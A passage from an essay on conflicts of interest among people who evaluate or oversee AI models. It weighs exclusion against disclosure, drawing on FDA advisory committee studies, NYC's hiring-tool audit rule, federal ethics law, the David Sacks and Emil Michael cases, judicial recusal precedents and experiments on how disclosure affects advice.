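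By the same logic, an AI overseer may need an account with an AI company but doesn't need its shares, which raise a separate question about financial stakes. But a small allowance would be less useful for AI than for cryptocurrency, because people can learn to transfer a stablecoin in an afternoon. METR's heaviest user of Claude Code, who ran agents for hours from detailed plans, had presumably needed many hours of practice to work that way, and that much practice can also make a person dependent on AI.

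### What it costs to exclude experts

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long faced the same choice between expertise and independence. It asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. It usually follows their advice, though it doesn't have to. The doctors who know most about a disease have often done paid work for the companies that make treatments for it.

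*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Peter Lurie and colleagues, 2006) covers 221 meetings of 16 drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a financial conflict. Overall, 28% of members and voting consultants disclosed one, but only 1% of members recused themselves. Nearly a fifth of the consulting arrangements were worth more than $10,000.

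Lurie and colleagues found a weak link between some types of conflict and how committee members voted. They then recounted the votes on particular drugs without the conflicted members. In most of those meetings, the margin became less favorable to the drug, but the majority decision never changed.

People who want to keep conflicted experts can fairly cite this result. But a recount that removes their votes can't undo the effect of what they said during the discussion or show how replacements would have voted. Many votes are also so lopsided that removing a few people could hardly change the outcome.

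The outcome was different at a meeting in February 2005, just after the study period, when a committee of 32 considered whether the painkillers Vioxx and Bextra should be on the market despite evidence that they could harm the heart. Gardiner Harris and Alex Berenson reported in the *New York Times* article *10 Voters on Panel Backing Pain Pills Had Industry Ties* (2005) that ten of the members had ties to the makers of such drugs.

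| Drug | Committee's vote | Vote without the ten members |
|---|---|---|
| Bextra | 17 to 13 for keeping it on the market | 12 to 8 against |
| Vioxx | 17 to 15 for allowing its return | 14 to 8 against |

The ten had voted nine to one in favor of each drug. Within two months, the FDA asked Bextra's maker to withdraw it anyway.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) is the more informative study because it distinguishes between kinds of ties. She analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011, and compared members with and without financial ties. She reports odds ratios, which the last column below converts into percentages for a question on which a member without ties would be equally likely to vote either way.

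| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the drug's sponsor, relative to a member without ties | Chance of voting for the sponsor if a member without ties has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Only to the sponsor | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, only for the sponsor | 4.97 | 83% |

The first result was not statistically significant, so members with ties on both sides may have been no more favorable to the sponsor than anyone else. The difference for members tied only to the sponsor was significant, but it doesn't prove that the money changed their votes. Companies may hire doctors who already like their products, though an agency choosing a committee has reason to worry either way.

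If AI tools affect people in a similar way, an evaluator who divides her work among several companies' models would be a safer choice than one who uses only the model under review. She would probably also know more about how the models compare. The result is encouraging for people who think overseers should use AI, but it comes from doctors with financial ties, and a favorite coding agent may not have the same effect as a consulting fee.

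Excluding conflicted experts may also lower the quality of a committee. In *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (2007), a study for the FDA, the consultancy Eastern Research Group found that advisers with more expertise were more likely to have needed a conflict-of-interest waiver. One would expect this if drug companies try to hire the best people.

In 2007 Congress made the FDA reduce the rate at which it granted conflict-of-interest waivers to committee members. In 2012 Congress removed that limit and told the agency to report each year on how many committee seats were vacant. The FDA can still let an expert with a conflict take part when it needs the expertise badly enough, but it has to publish the waiver.

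In April 2025 the FDA announced that, where the law allowed, it would stop employees of the companies it regulates from serving as members of its committees, except when it could not get their expertise elsewhere. Industry representatives on these committees generally had no vote, so the change does little about voting doctors who have consulting contracts.

Vacancy counts are a poor measure of how much expertise committees lose to conflict rules. A seat may be empty because the agency was slow to fill it or because a busy surgeon didn't want the work, and a full committee may still lack the best person to evaluate a particular drug.

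### The supply of AI evaluators

AI oversight bodies have far fewer people to choose from than the FDA, which can recruit from every medical school in the United States. The evidence on how few is mostly indirect.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors use confidential information to check AI companies' safety and security claims. They want these auditors to be free from commercial influence and to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. A single organization may not have all this expertise, so they suggest that several could work together. They consider increasing the number of audit providers quickly, without lowering quality, one of the field's most urgent challenges.

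They also define four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor can verify without relying on the company's word. The best current work reaches only the first level, and the top two are not yet feasible. More staff alone would not fix this, because some of the necessary methods don't exist, but people are still needed to invent those methods while others carry on with the audits.

Five of the 48 authors work for METR or Apollo Research, which could get more audit work if governments adopted the proposal. But organizations that only wanted business for themselves would be unlikely to ask for more competitors.

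The international network's guide also suggests that the field is young. The network wrote it for prospective as well as existing evaluators, and it focuses on running tests that others have built, because newcomers will probably start there. It leaves open which steps evaluators should prioritize when they can't do them all.

Broad exclusions do more harm when few people are qualified to oversee a model. If 20 people can test a new model for a particular danger and 15 of them rely on its developer's tools, excluding the 15 leaves five to handle every release from that company, and those five may know its models least well. The oversight body could bring in someone who relies on a rival's model, but only if that person also understands the danger. Very few experts on, say, biological weapons may also be able to get the best out of an AI model, so an oversight body might reasonably accept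 one who uses Claude heavily.

These numbers are invented, and the true proportion of qualified evaluators who depend on any one company is unknown. An oversight body could find out by asking its candidates, and should do so before adopting a strict rule or rejecting one as impractical.

### Practicing on an institution's account

People who want to keep heavy users out can reasonably reply that an oversight body can buy accounts for testing, give its staff time to practice on them, and expect them to do their other work without the model under review. The staff would then learn how the model behaves without depending on it for their own productivity.

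This reply mostly succeeds for elicitation. Evaluators can practice deliberately, with proper records and separate practice questions, and they will probably learn more that way than by asking a chatbot to edit their emails. They need institutional access in any case, because a private subscription may not let them change important settings or turn off the safeguards. An institution can also require its staff to practice on several companies' models, whereas many private users stick with one.

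The reply is less convincing for faults that emerge over time, many of which people discover while trying to finish something they care about. A tester who discards a program after a week will miss subtle errors that an engineer would find while maintaining it for six months. An oversight body could give its testers long projects with real consequences. But if it came to need the results, it would depend on the product, and its staff would have much the same reason as other heavy users to want the product to stay available.

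Practice also costs money. If each evaluator spent five hours of a 40-hour week on it, a team of eight would lose one full-time person's hours. Private use provides some of that practice for free. A large government agency could afford to replace it with paid practice more easily than a small nonprofit could. Either might struggle to recruit engineers who are used to working with AI if they had to give up their preferred tool.

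Oversight requires experience with AI, but not every experienced person needs a vote. The FDA sometimes invites an expert with a conflict of interest to speak to a committee as a nonvoting guest. An AI oversight body could likewise ask heavy users to show its evaluators how they work and where the model fails, and leave the finding to people who depend less on the model.

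## The case for excluding users and people with a financial stake

People who favor exclusion would let heavy users and shareholders explain how a model works, but not decide whether it is acceptable. An honest evaluator can be biased without noticing, and outsiders can't inspect her motives. If she clears a model she depends on, nobody will know whether someone else would have reached a different verdict. Replacing her before the work begins avoids this problem, and is easy if another qualified person is available.

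Exclusion can also protect a sound finding. A company can dismiss a harsh report if one of the evaluators owns shares in a competitor, even if every test was fair. A fixed rule that applies to everyone also makes it easier for people to step aside, because they can do so without admitting bias.

### New York City's rule for hiring tools

One existing law on AI already treats use as a reason to disqualify an auditor. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a requirement that an independent auditor check any such tool for bias no more than a year before an employer uses it. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city does not accept auditors who:

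- work for the vendor that makes or sells the tool, or for the employer or agency that plans to use it;
- "were involved in using, developing, or distributing" the tool, wherever they work now;
- have a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in the employer, agency or vendor.

An auditor can end a conflict of interest created by her job or her shares by resigning or selling, but she can't undo her past use of a tool. The final rule, as summarized by the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy, covers anyone who "is or was" involved with the tool, and it has no time limit or minimum amount of use.

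The city probably wanted to stop people from auditing their own decisions. A bias audit normally relies on historical data from employers' use of the tool. If the tool advanced 30% of the women who applied and 50% of the men, the auditor would divide 30 by 50 and report an impact ratio of 0.6 for women. Someone who had used the tool to hire people would have helped produce those numbers, and a low ratio might mean she had taken part in discrimination.

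Heavy users of AI can worry both about losing a convenient product and about finding flaws in work they have already relied on. An engineer who has spent six months shipping code written by a model has a reason to hope that the code contains no hidden errors.

The arithmetic in a bias audit is fixed, but the auditor still makes choices. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection guidance lets her choose the period and region the data covers, provided the published summary explains where the data came from. She may also leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and use test data if there is too little historical data. An auditor who wanted the tool to pass could make each of these choices in its favor, and an AI evaluator who designs her own tests has far more freedom.

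The rule is much harder to apply when the tool is a general-purpose assistant. Suppose an employer has ChatGPT score job applications. On a narrow reading, the tool is the employer's scoring system, including its instructions to the model and the cutoff score for an interview. An auditor who uses ChatGPT to edit her letters has never used that system, so she can do the audit. On a broad reading, the tool is ChatGPT itself, and the rule would exclude nearly every auditor, including one who tried it once in 2023. Taken literally, the rule might even exclude an auditor for running test applications through the tool during the audit, which the city can't have intended.

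The narrow reading makes more sense for hiring, but it wouldn't help people who evaluate the model itself. If lawmakers copied the city's wording into a law on AI evaluation, the seven METR employees who used Claude Code in January 2026 could never assess it again. Lawmakers would need to specify how much use disqualifies someone and for how long.

### The criminal conflict statute

American law on officials' financial interests is more detailed. The main statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, is a criminal law, and a prosecutor has to prove each of its elements. The table applies these elements to an official who owns shares in an AI company.

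| Element | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Executive branch employee | Includes part-time and unpaid advisers, but not the president, members of Congress or federal judges | A White House adviser on AI, but not a senator with the same shares |
| Personal and substantial participation | Deciding, recommending, advising or investigating in a way that matters to the result | Recommending which company's model an agency should buy |
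| Particular matter | A contract, application or investigation, or a rule for an identifiable group such as one industry | A testing rule for AI developers, but not a tax reform for the whole economy |
| Financial interest | The official's own interest or that of a spouse, minor child, business partner, employer or prospective employer | Shares in her husband's name |
| Direct and predictable effect | A real chance that the matter will change the value of the interest, by any amount | A contract that would raise the company's revenue |
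| Knowledge | The official knows about the interest | Shares she listed on her own disclosure form |

The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years if the violation was willful. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that the official favored the company or that the government lost money.

In *United States v. Mississippi Valley Generating Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court applied an earlier version of the federal conflict-of-interest law to Adolphe Wenzell, an executive at the investment bank First Boston. Wenzell had advised the government, part-time and without pay, on a contract for a power plant that his bank was likely to help finance. The Court refused to enforce the contract, although it had no proof of corruption, because Congress had aimed the law at "conduct that tempts dishonor" as well as at dishonor itself.

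The Office of Government Ethics lets an official own up to $15,000 of publicly traded stock in a company while working on a matter that involves it. For an industry-wide rule, the limits are $25,000 in each affected company and $50,000 across all of them. Diversified mutual funds have no limit. These allowances do not cover shares in private companies, and many leading AI companies have been private for most of their history.

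An official with a larger interest can ask for a waiver. Before she starts work on the matter, she must disclose the interest in full, and the official who appointed her must decide in writing that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of her services. The statute contains no dollar figure for this test.

None of this covers someone who merely likes a chatbot. But the structure could be useful for AI oversight, because it considers the size of an interest, the person's role and the type of decision separately, and requires the person to wait for permission.

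### The waivers for David Sacks

David Sacks, co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He served unpaid as a special government employee, a category for temporary advisers, and kept his position at Craft.

Sacks sold large holdings before and after he started as U.S. crypto czar. Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, reported that Sacks and his firm had divested more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. Axios (2025) reported that he was also divesting stakes in large AI companies such as xAI and Meta, according to a White House memo that appeared online that June.

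He and Craft also kept many technology investments. The *New York Times* investigation *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025) counted 708, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI.

The White House gave Sacks two waivers in March 2025, one for crypto and one for AI. The Lever's *Trump issues ethics waiver for his AI crypto czar* quotes the crypto waiver, which covered conflicts in "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry. This waiver allowed Sacks to help write rules for the whole industry, but did not clear him to work on matters such as a contract with one company he partly owned.

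Senator Elizabeth Warren examined the crypto waiver in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. The White House had acknowledged that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments, but it granted the waiver because his remaining private stakes in digital asset companies made up less than 3.8% of his investment assets.

Measuring an interest as a percentage of an official's investments makes a waiver easier to get the richer the official is. Sacks is a billionaire. If his investments were worth $1 billion, 3.8% of them would be $38 million, about 1,500 times the $25,000 in listed shares an ordinary employee can hold while working on an industry-wide rule. $38 million is a lot of money to almost anyone, though a rich person may well care less about a given sum than a poor one. Warren also objected that the public couldn't check the percentage, because Sacks's financial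 disclosure form was not public.

In The Public's Radio's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, called Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis. She compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance.

Sacks replied that he had given up hundreds of millions of dollars in promising investments and that the job had cost him money. Supporters in the technology industry thought the country needed him, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, said he had never seen Sacks "sharper or more necessary". They have a reasonable point about expertise, because few investors would agree to advise the government, even for a few months, if they had to sell everything first. Sacks's sales also removed his most obvious conflicts, including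 his stake in xAI.

But knowing what Sacks gave up does little to help the public judge how the investments he kept might have affected him. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had concluded he had no conflicts, which is hard to reconcile with the crypto waiver, since an official with no conflict doesn't need one. The White House had to consult the ethics office about the waiver, but it made the decision itself.

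In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order, which Sacks had helped shape, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered onerous. Technology investors had wanted such an order for months, but Sacks may have supported it simply because he thought it was good policy. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, who opposed the order, said he had a bigger problem with Sacks's judgment than with his conflicts of interest. A conflict rule can only remove one reason to doubt an adviser's advice; it can't settle a disagreement about judgment, since an adviser with no investments might have given the same advice.

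As a special government employee, Sacks was also limited to 130 days of work in any 365-day period, counting any day on which he did more than trivial work. In September 2025, Senator Warren's office (2025) asked whether he had exceeded the limit. The limit matters because the more flexible ethics rules for special government employees are meant for people who serve briefly.

He resigned in March 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, a critical profile by a group that opposes corporate influence in government. He now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, whose first members Trump appointed that month, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). For temporary employees who serve on federal advisory committees, officials can grant a different waiver under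 the statute if the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict.

He remained influential after leaving his old post. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* described him as a top Trump adviser on AI, and he told the network that fears about the technology were "becoming a panic". Two months later, Hashim (2026) found in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* that two of the three directors of a political group campaigning for lighter AI regulation were senior executives at Craft.

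### A Pentagon official's xAI shares

Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, owned part of xAI. On December 18, 2025, seven months after he took the job, the Office of Government Ethics gave him a certificate of divestiture, which lets officials who sell assets for ethics reasons postpone the capital gains tax. Four days later, the Pentagon announced an agreement to offer xAI's models to its staff. Michael sold his shares on January 9, 2026, and IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* puts the sale at $24 million.

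He therefore still owned part of xAI when his department made a deal with it. This does not prove that he broke the law, because a prosecutor would have to show that he took part personally and substantially in the agreement, and a waiver could have allowed him to do so. But if he did take part without a waiver, his plan to sell would not be a defense, because the statute applies until the official gives up the interest.

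Officials in his position also have a great deal of power over xAI's competitors. Constantin's *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (2026) describes court-released emails in which Michael argued with Anthropic's chief executive about the company's guardrails on its AI. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports that in October he said he would use export controls and other powers against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government. An official who owns shares in one AI company could gain from being tough on another, so a rule that covers only decisions about the company whose shares he owns would be too narrow.

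### Recusal for the sake of appearance

Judges sometimes have to withdraw even when they have no financial interest. Under 28 U.S.C. 455(a), a federal judge must step aside from any case in which "his impartiality might reasonably be questioned". Courts apply this test from the point of view of a reasonable observer who knows the relevant facts. That answers some of Thompson's worry about appearances, because rumor or uninformed suspicion is not enough to require recusal.

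A judge's ruling can be set aside over a conflict of interest even if he was unaware of the conflict. In *Liljeberg v. Health Services Acquisition Corp.* (1988), a judge had ruled on who owned a hospital company while he was a trustee of Loyola University, which stood to benefit from a land deal with the winner. He said he had forgotten about the university's interest. The Supreme Court accepted that he might not have known about it when he ruled, but still upheld the decision to set aside his judgment, because an observer would find it hard to believe that he had forgotten.

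*Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009) applied similar reasoning to a state judge under the Constitution. A West Virginia jury had ordered Massey to pay $50 million. While Massey prepared its appeal, its chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent $3 million to help Brent Benjamin win a seat on the state's highest court, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin refused to recuse himself, saying he could be impartial, and joined a 3–2 majority that overturned the verdict.

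The US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Benjamin should have withdrawn. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that a judge's search of his own motives is private and hard to review, so the law needs an objective standard. He found that the size and timing of Blankenship's spending created a serious risk of bias, though he did not find that Benjamin was actually biased.

Chief Justice John Roberts objected that the standard was too vague and listed 40 questions it left open, such as how much spending is too much. He feared that litigants would accuse judges of bias more often, which would lower public confidence. When the West Virginia court heard the case again without Benjamin, Massey still won. Supporters of recusal can reply that the second ruling still had value because nobody could attribute it to Blankenship's money.

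Federal executive employees are also subject to a rule about the appearance of bias. An employee should not work without permission on a matter involving specific parties if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality. The rule specifically mentions business relationships with a party, except for "a routine consumer transaction".

This exception would probably cover a regulator with a $20 monthly chatbot subscription. Free credits or early access to an unreleased model would be harder to describe as routine, and even a paying customer could raise questions if she used the product for eleven hours a day. An appearance test can take all these facts into account, but it is vague, as Roberts complained, so an oversight body that adopted one would need to publish examples.

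### Shares and job changes among AI auditors

These government rules do not cover private evaluators such as METR. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead outside auditors of AI companies should own no direct equity in the company they audit and should disclose any indirect conflicts. Under their proposal, other members of the audit team may own such equity if they disclose it.

Brundage and colleagues first write that individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess. They then limit the ban to lead auditors, because so many experts own shares in AI companies that excluding them all could leave too few people to do the work. Their proposal is less strict than the rule for federal judges, who must withdraw from a case if they own even one share in a company that is a party to it.

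Someone who wants stricter rules could object that a junior member of the team may decide how to prompt the model or how many attempts it gets. Both choices can change the result, and the lead auditor may not know enough about them to correct them. The proposal recognizes a similar risk, that a lead auditor might act as a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. One remedy it suggests is to make lead auditors sign their findings, since this has improved results in financial auditing.

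Index funds need separate treatment because they often include large technology companies that own part of an AI developer. Brundage and colleagues class these holdings as indirect and suggest adapting existing rules on auditors' investments. If an AI company made up 1% of a retirement fund and lost half its value, the fund would lose 0.5%. On $100,000 of savings, that is $500, much less than a former employee with a large grant of shares might lose.

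Private shares are harder to handle. Former employees of AI companies often can't sell them at short notice, since there is no public market and the company may control when they can sell. The proposal leaves detailed standards for such cases to future work.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, faced this problem with her shares in OpenAI, where she used to work. She has written that she sold all of them to minimize any real or perceived conflict with METR's work, and that she would have sold sooner if she could have. OpenAI did not let her donate the shares, put them in a charitable fund or give them to another employee. In September 2021, she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity.

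The pledge reduced her personal stake without a sale. If her shares had risen by $100,000, she would have kept $20,000 before tax. She could still have cared about what the charities received, so the pledge was weaker than divestment, but it was a good substitute while she could not sell.

Selling her shares did not remove every pressure on Barnes. She thinks confidentiality agreements and AI companies' informal power have done more to keep researchers from criticizing the companies than worry about equity has. A company can become less keen to collaborate or make life harder for a critic's colleagues. A rule on shares would not address confidentiality agreements or this informal power.

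Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, but don't specify its length. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could work on the audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. The proposal's specific safeguards concern money, jobs and advisory roles, so an auditor with no such ties could lead an audit of a model she used all day.

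### Stakes that people can't sell

The obvious objection to excluding users is that conflict-of-interest rules were made for shares, which an official can sell before returning to work the next day. An engineer has no equivalent way to give up how she has learned to write code. If she has to recuse herself whenever her favorite model comes up for review, she may have no work left to do. Her stake also has no market price to measure it by.

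Supporters of exclusion have a good answer to part of this objection. Recusal has always covered interests that people can't sell, as well as those they can. Judges withdraw from cases that involve their relatives, and Benjamin could not have returned the election. Cooling-off periods exist because a former employee can't sell her friendships or loyalty and has to wait for them to fade. Shares are also harder to sell than the objection assumes, as Barnes found. When someone can't get rid of an interest, she is usually kept out of the decision until she can.

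An oversight body can also measure use without a market price. Account records show how many hours someone spent with a product, and her employer can ask what she would use instead. The body could exclude people above a certain number of hours from the final decision on that product, much as the ethics office uses a $15,000 threshold for stock. The number of hours would be somewhat arbitrary, as the stock threshold is. Private accounts would be harder to check, and evaluators might hide their use to keep interesting work.

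A waiting period would be less reliable for conflicts that come from using a model than for those that come from a job. An evaluator could switch to another company's model for three months before a review, but she might spend those months looking forward to switching back. She would also get less work done and know less about the latest version of the model she was about to assess.

A more serious difficulty is that exclusion could leave too few evaluators. If five of ten qualified evaluators relied mainly on Claude, three on ChatGPT and two on Gemini, excluding those who relied mainly on the model under review would leave five people to assess Claude, seven to assess ChatGPT and eight to assess Gemini, which is manageable. But if all ten used all three models heavily, a ban on heavy users would leave nobody to assess any of them.

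Excluding people based on how much they use AI would also exclude the wrong people. If AI use works like the financial ties in Pham-Kanter's FDA study, an evaluator who moves easily between three models is a safer choice than one who depends on a single product, even if she uses AI more. An exclusion rule should therefore be based on how much worse off she would be without the model under review.

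The case for exclusion is strongest when an evaluator depends on one company's product, the company can take away her access, and she would have the final say on whether a model is safe to release. Another evaluator can often take over that decision. The case is much weaker for someone who designs tests for every company's models, because she can do most of her work without ruling on the model she prefers.

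## The case for disclosure, and whether disclosure works

Supporters of disclosure would let an evaluator who depends on Claude vote on Claude if she first states how much she uses it, who pays for it and what she would lose without it. The oversight body keeps her expertise, and readers who know her situation can decide how cautiously to treat her conclusions.

An evaluator can also fill in a disclosure form in a few minutes, whereas finding someone to replace her might take weeks. Disclosure works for interests that she can't sell or put a price on. A declaration can give the number of hours someone used a model last month, but an exclusion rule needs a cutoff, so a person with 99 hours might stay on a team while a colleague with 101 has to leave.

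Other remedies depend on disclosure too. A manager can't ask an evaluator to step aside, or pair her with someone who relies on a different model, without knowing about her stake. Disclosure also helps researchers study whether conflicts affect decisions. Lurie and colleagues could recount the FDA committees' votes without the conflicted members only because those members had declared their ties. Nobody can run a similar analysis on AI evaluators until they start to record which AI tools they use.

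All this assumes that people will declare the interests that matter, and that whoever receives the declarations will use them well. Much of the evidence on these two points is discouraging.

### What overseers have to declare

Most rules for AI evaluators and expert panels contain a general duty to disclose conflicts of interest but don't mention personal use. METR, for example, commits to "mitigating conflicts of interest where possible, and disclosing any unmitigated conflicts" in its reports on companies. Its public summary doesn't list the interests that count. METR discloses on the same page that the organization uses free tokens from AI companies, but someone reading a particular report can't tell from this how much its authors rely on the company's model.

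In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute says evaluators "should disclose their relationship with the model or system developer or deployer". The stated purpose is to help the audience judge possible biases and decide whether more independent testing is needed. A customer has a relationship with a developer, so the disclosure wording could cover personal use, but the advice doesn't mention that or free access.

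In March 2025, the European Commission set up a scientific panel of independent experts that advises regulators on general-purpose AI models and can alert them to serious risks (Implementing Regulation 2025/454). Article 68 of the EU's AI Act requires the experts to show "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models", and each must publish a declaration of interests. Read literally, the independence requirement might exclude a scientist who can't work without ChatGPT, though lawmakers probably had jobs and money in mind. The article doesn't specify whether experts must declare a subscription or free credits.

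The United Nations General Assembly created a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members must also disclose conflicts of interest, again with no specific mention of the AI tools they use. Personal use matters less here because the panel summarizes research and doesn't decide whether a particular model is acceptable.

AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations of AI systems, has more detailed questions. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organizations, published it in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, founded and chairs the forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR and the research organization RAND among the other founding members and reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. In *Who Can Evaluate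 AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) describe AEF-1 as a test of whether a specific evaluation had enough access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about its methods.

AEF-1 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". The checklist includes narrower questions, such as whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

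*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critical blog post, argues that these narrower questions have large gaps. One of the evaluators on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment because the evaluator did not yet work there. The question also did not cover a METR employee who had recently left OpenAI and then worked on a report assessing OpenAI. Scientific journals usually avoid this problem by asking about the past as well as the present. *PNAS*, for instance, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

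Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own transparency disclosures. The general duty to disclose would also cover most of his examples. But people filling in a checklist tend to answer the questions on it, and an engineer who has never thought of Claude Code as a conflict of interest won't report it unprompted. The checklist questions he discusses concern jobs and ownership, and he argues that the standard can't deal with an evaluator's hope of future access to a company's systems. That hope is similar to a heavy user's stake.

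He also objects that AEF-1 does not expressly prevent one AI company from controlling the organization that evaluates its rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI because of it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

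Other proposals also concentrate on business ties. In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked that evaluators working inside AI companies "disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest". They also ruled out "other significant commercial business" between an evaluation organization and the AI companies. That might apply to an organization that spends heavily on a company's models, but hardly to one employee's subscription. Brundage and colleagues want to require auditors to disclose financial relationships, which would cover free credits only if credits count as financial.

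Medical journals have a better form. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks authors to list their grants, consulting fees, shares and other ties from the past 36 months. One entry covers "equipment, materials, drugs, medical writing, gifts or other services", and another covers any remaining financial or non-financial interests. An AI evaluator would list free tokens under the first. She could list her reliance on a product she pays for under the second, though few people would think to do so unless asked. A form for AI evaluators could ask directly how many hours a week they use the system under review, who pays for it, and what they would use if it disappeared.

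### What evaluation reports have disclosed

For *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Reuel and colleagues read 20 evaluation reports, published between October 2023 and February 2025, on leading AI models. Some reports came from the companies that made the models and others from outside evaluators. The researchers scored each report from 0 to 2 on nine kinds of background information, one of which combined the selection of the evaluators, their conflicts of interest and the contracts behind the evaluation.

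Only three of the 20 reports gave any of this information, and none gave enough for the top score. Those three mostly described contracts with people whose performance the researchers compared with the model's, rather than the terms for the main evaluation team. So at most three reports, and quite possibly none, disclosed an evaluator's conflicts.

All three reports were by companies describing their own models, two by Google and one by Cohere. The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes scored zero in this category. Some of these evaluators may have had no conflicts, but a reader can't tell whether they had none or didn't disclose them.

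The reports predate AEF-1, and METR's disclosure of the job talks suggests that practice has improved since. The reports also broke few rules, because only 8 of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined called for information of this kind.

The same researchers interviewed ten people who work on or with AI evaluations. Several said that people mostly judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and previous work. Policymakers often have little time or technical background and read evaluation reports only at a high level, so the people who act on the findings may never see a disclosure in an appendix.

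### The jars of coins

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, reports the best-known experiment on disclosure. It tested whether people advised by someone with a conflict of interest make better decisions when they know about the conflict.

Participants called estimators guessed how much money was in a jar of coins, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. They earned more the closer they got. Other participants, the advisers, could examine the jar closely and knew a range that contained the true value. Each adviser suggested a figure to an estimator, who then made a guess.

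The researchers paid some advisers more if the estimator guessed accurately and others more if the estimator guessed too high, which gave those advisers a reason to exaggerate. The researchers told only some of the estimators about this second arrangement.

| What the adviser earned money for | Adviser's average suggestion | Estimator's average guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
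| A high guess, without disclosure | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| A high guess, with disclosure | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict guessed $6.02 below the suggestion on average, compared with $3.35 for those who didn't know, so disclosure increased the discount by $2.67. But it also made the advisers exaggerate by another $4, so the estimators guessed $1.33 higher than they did without disclosure. On average, the estimators earned less with disclosure and the advisers earned more.

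Disclosure should do less harm in an AI evaluation than in this game. The advisers were strangers to the estimators, had no reputation to protect and earned money by misleading them. An evaluator usually signs her work, has colleagues who can check it and wants other people to hire her. She also gets no bonus for giving a model a higher safety score.

The estimators' difficulty is more likely to carry over. They knew which way the advice was biased, but not by how much. Someone who learns that an evaluator spends 290 hours a month with Claude Code has the same problem, because he can't tell from the disclosure whether to trust her report 5% less or 50% less. If she did careful work, the right discount may be 0%, but he can't learn that from the disclosure either.

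### Why disclosure can backfire

Cain and his colleagues suggested two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their figure may inflate it in advance. Disclosure may also lead to moral licensing, in which doing one honorable thing makes people feel freer to do something less honorable afterwards. An adviser who has disclosed a conflict may feel that listeners are now responsible for protecting themselves.

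The same three researchers followed this up in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) and found support for the moral explanation. People considered biased advice more acceptable if the adviser had disclosed the conflict.

This could matter even if an evaluator doesn't exaggerate on purpose. When deciding whether to spend another day trying to make a model misbehave, she may be quicker to stop if she feels that the form has already dealt with her conflict. This is a guess about AI evaluation, since the experiments involved people giving advice in simple games. An oversight body could reduce the risk by telling evaluators that the declaration doesn't lower the standard for their work.

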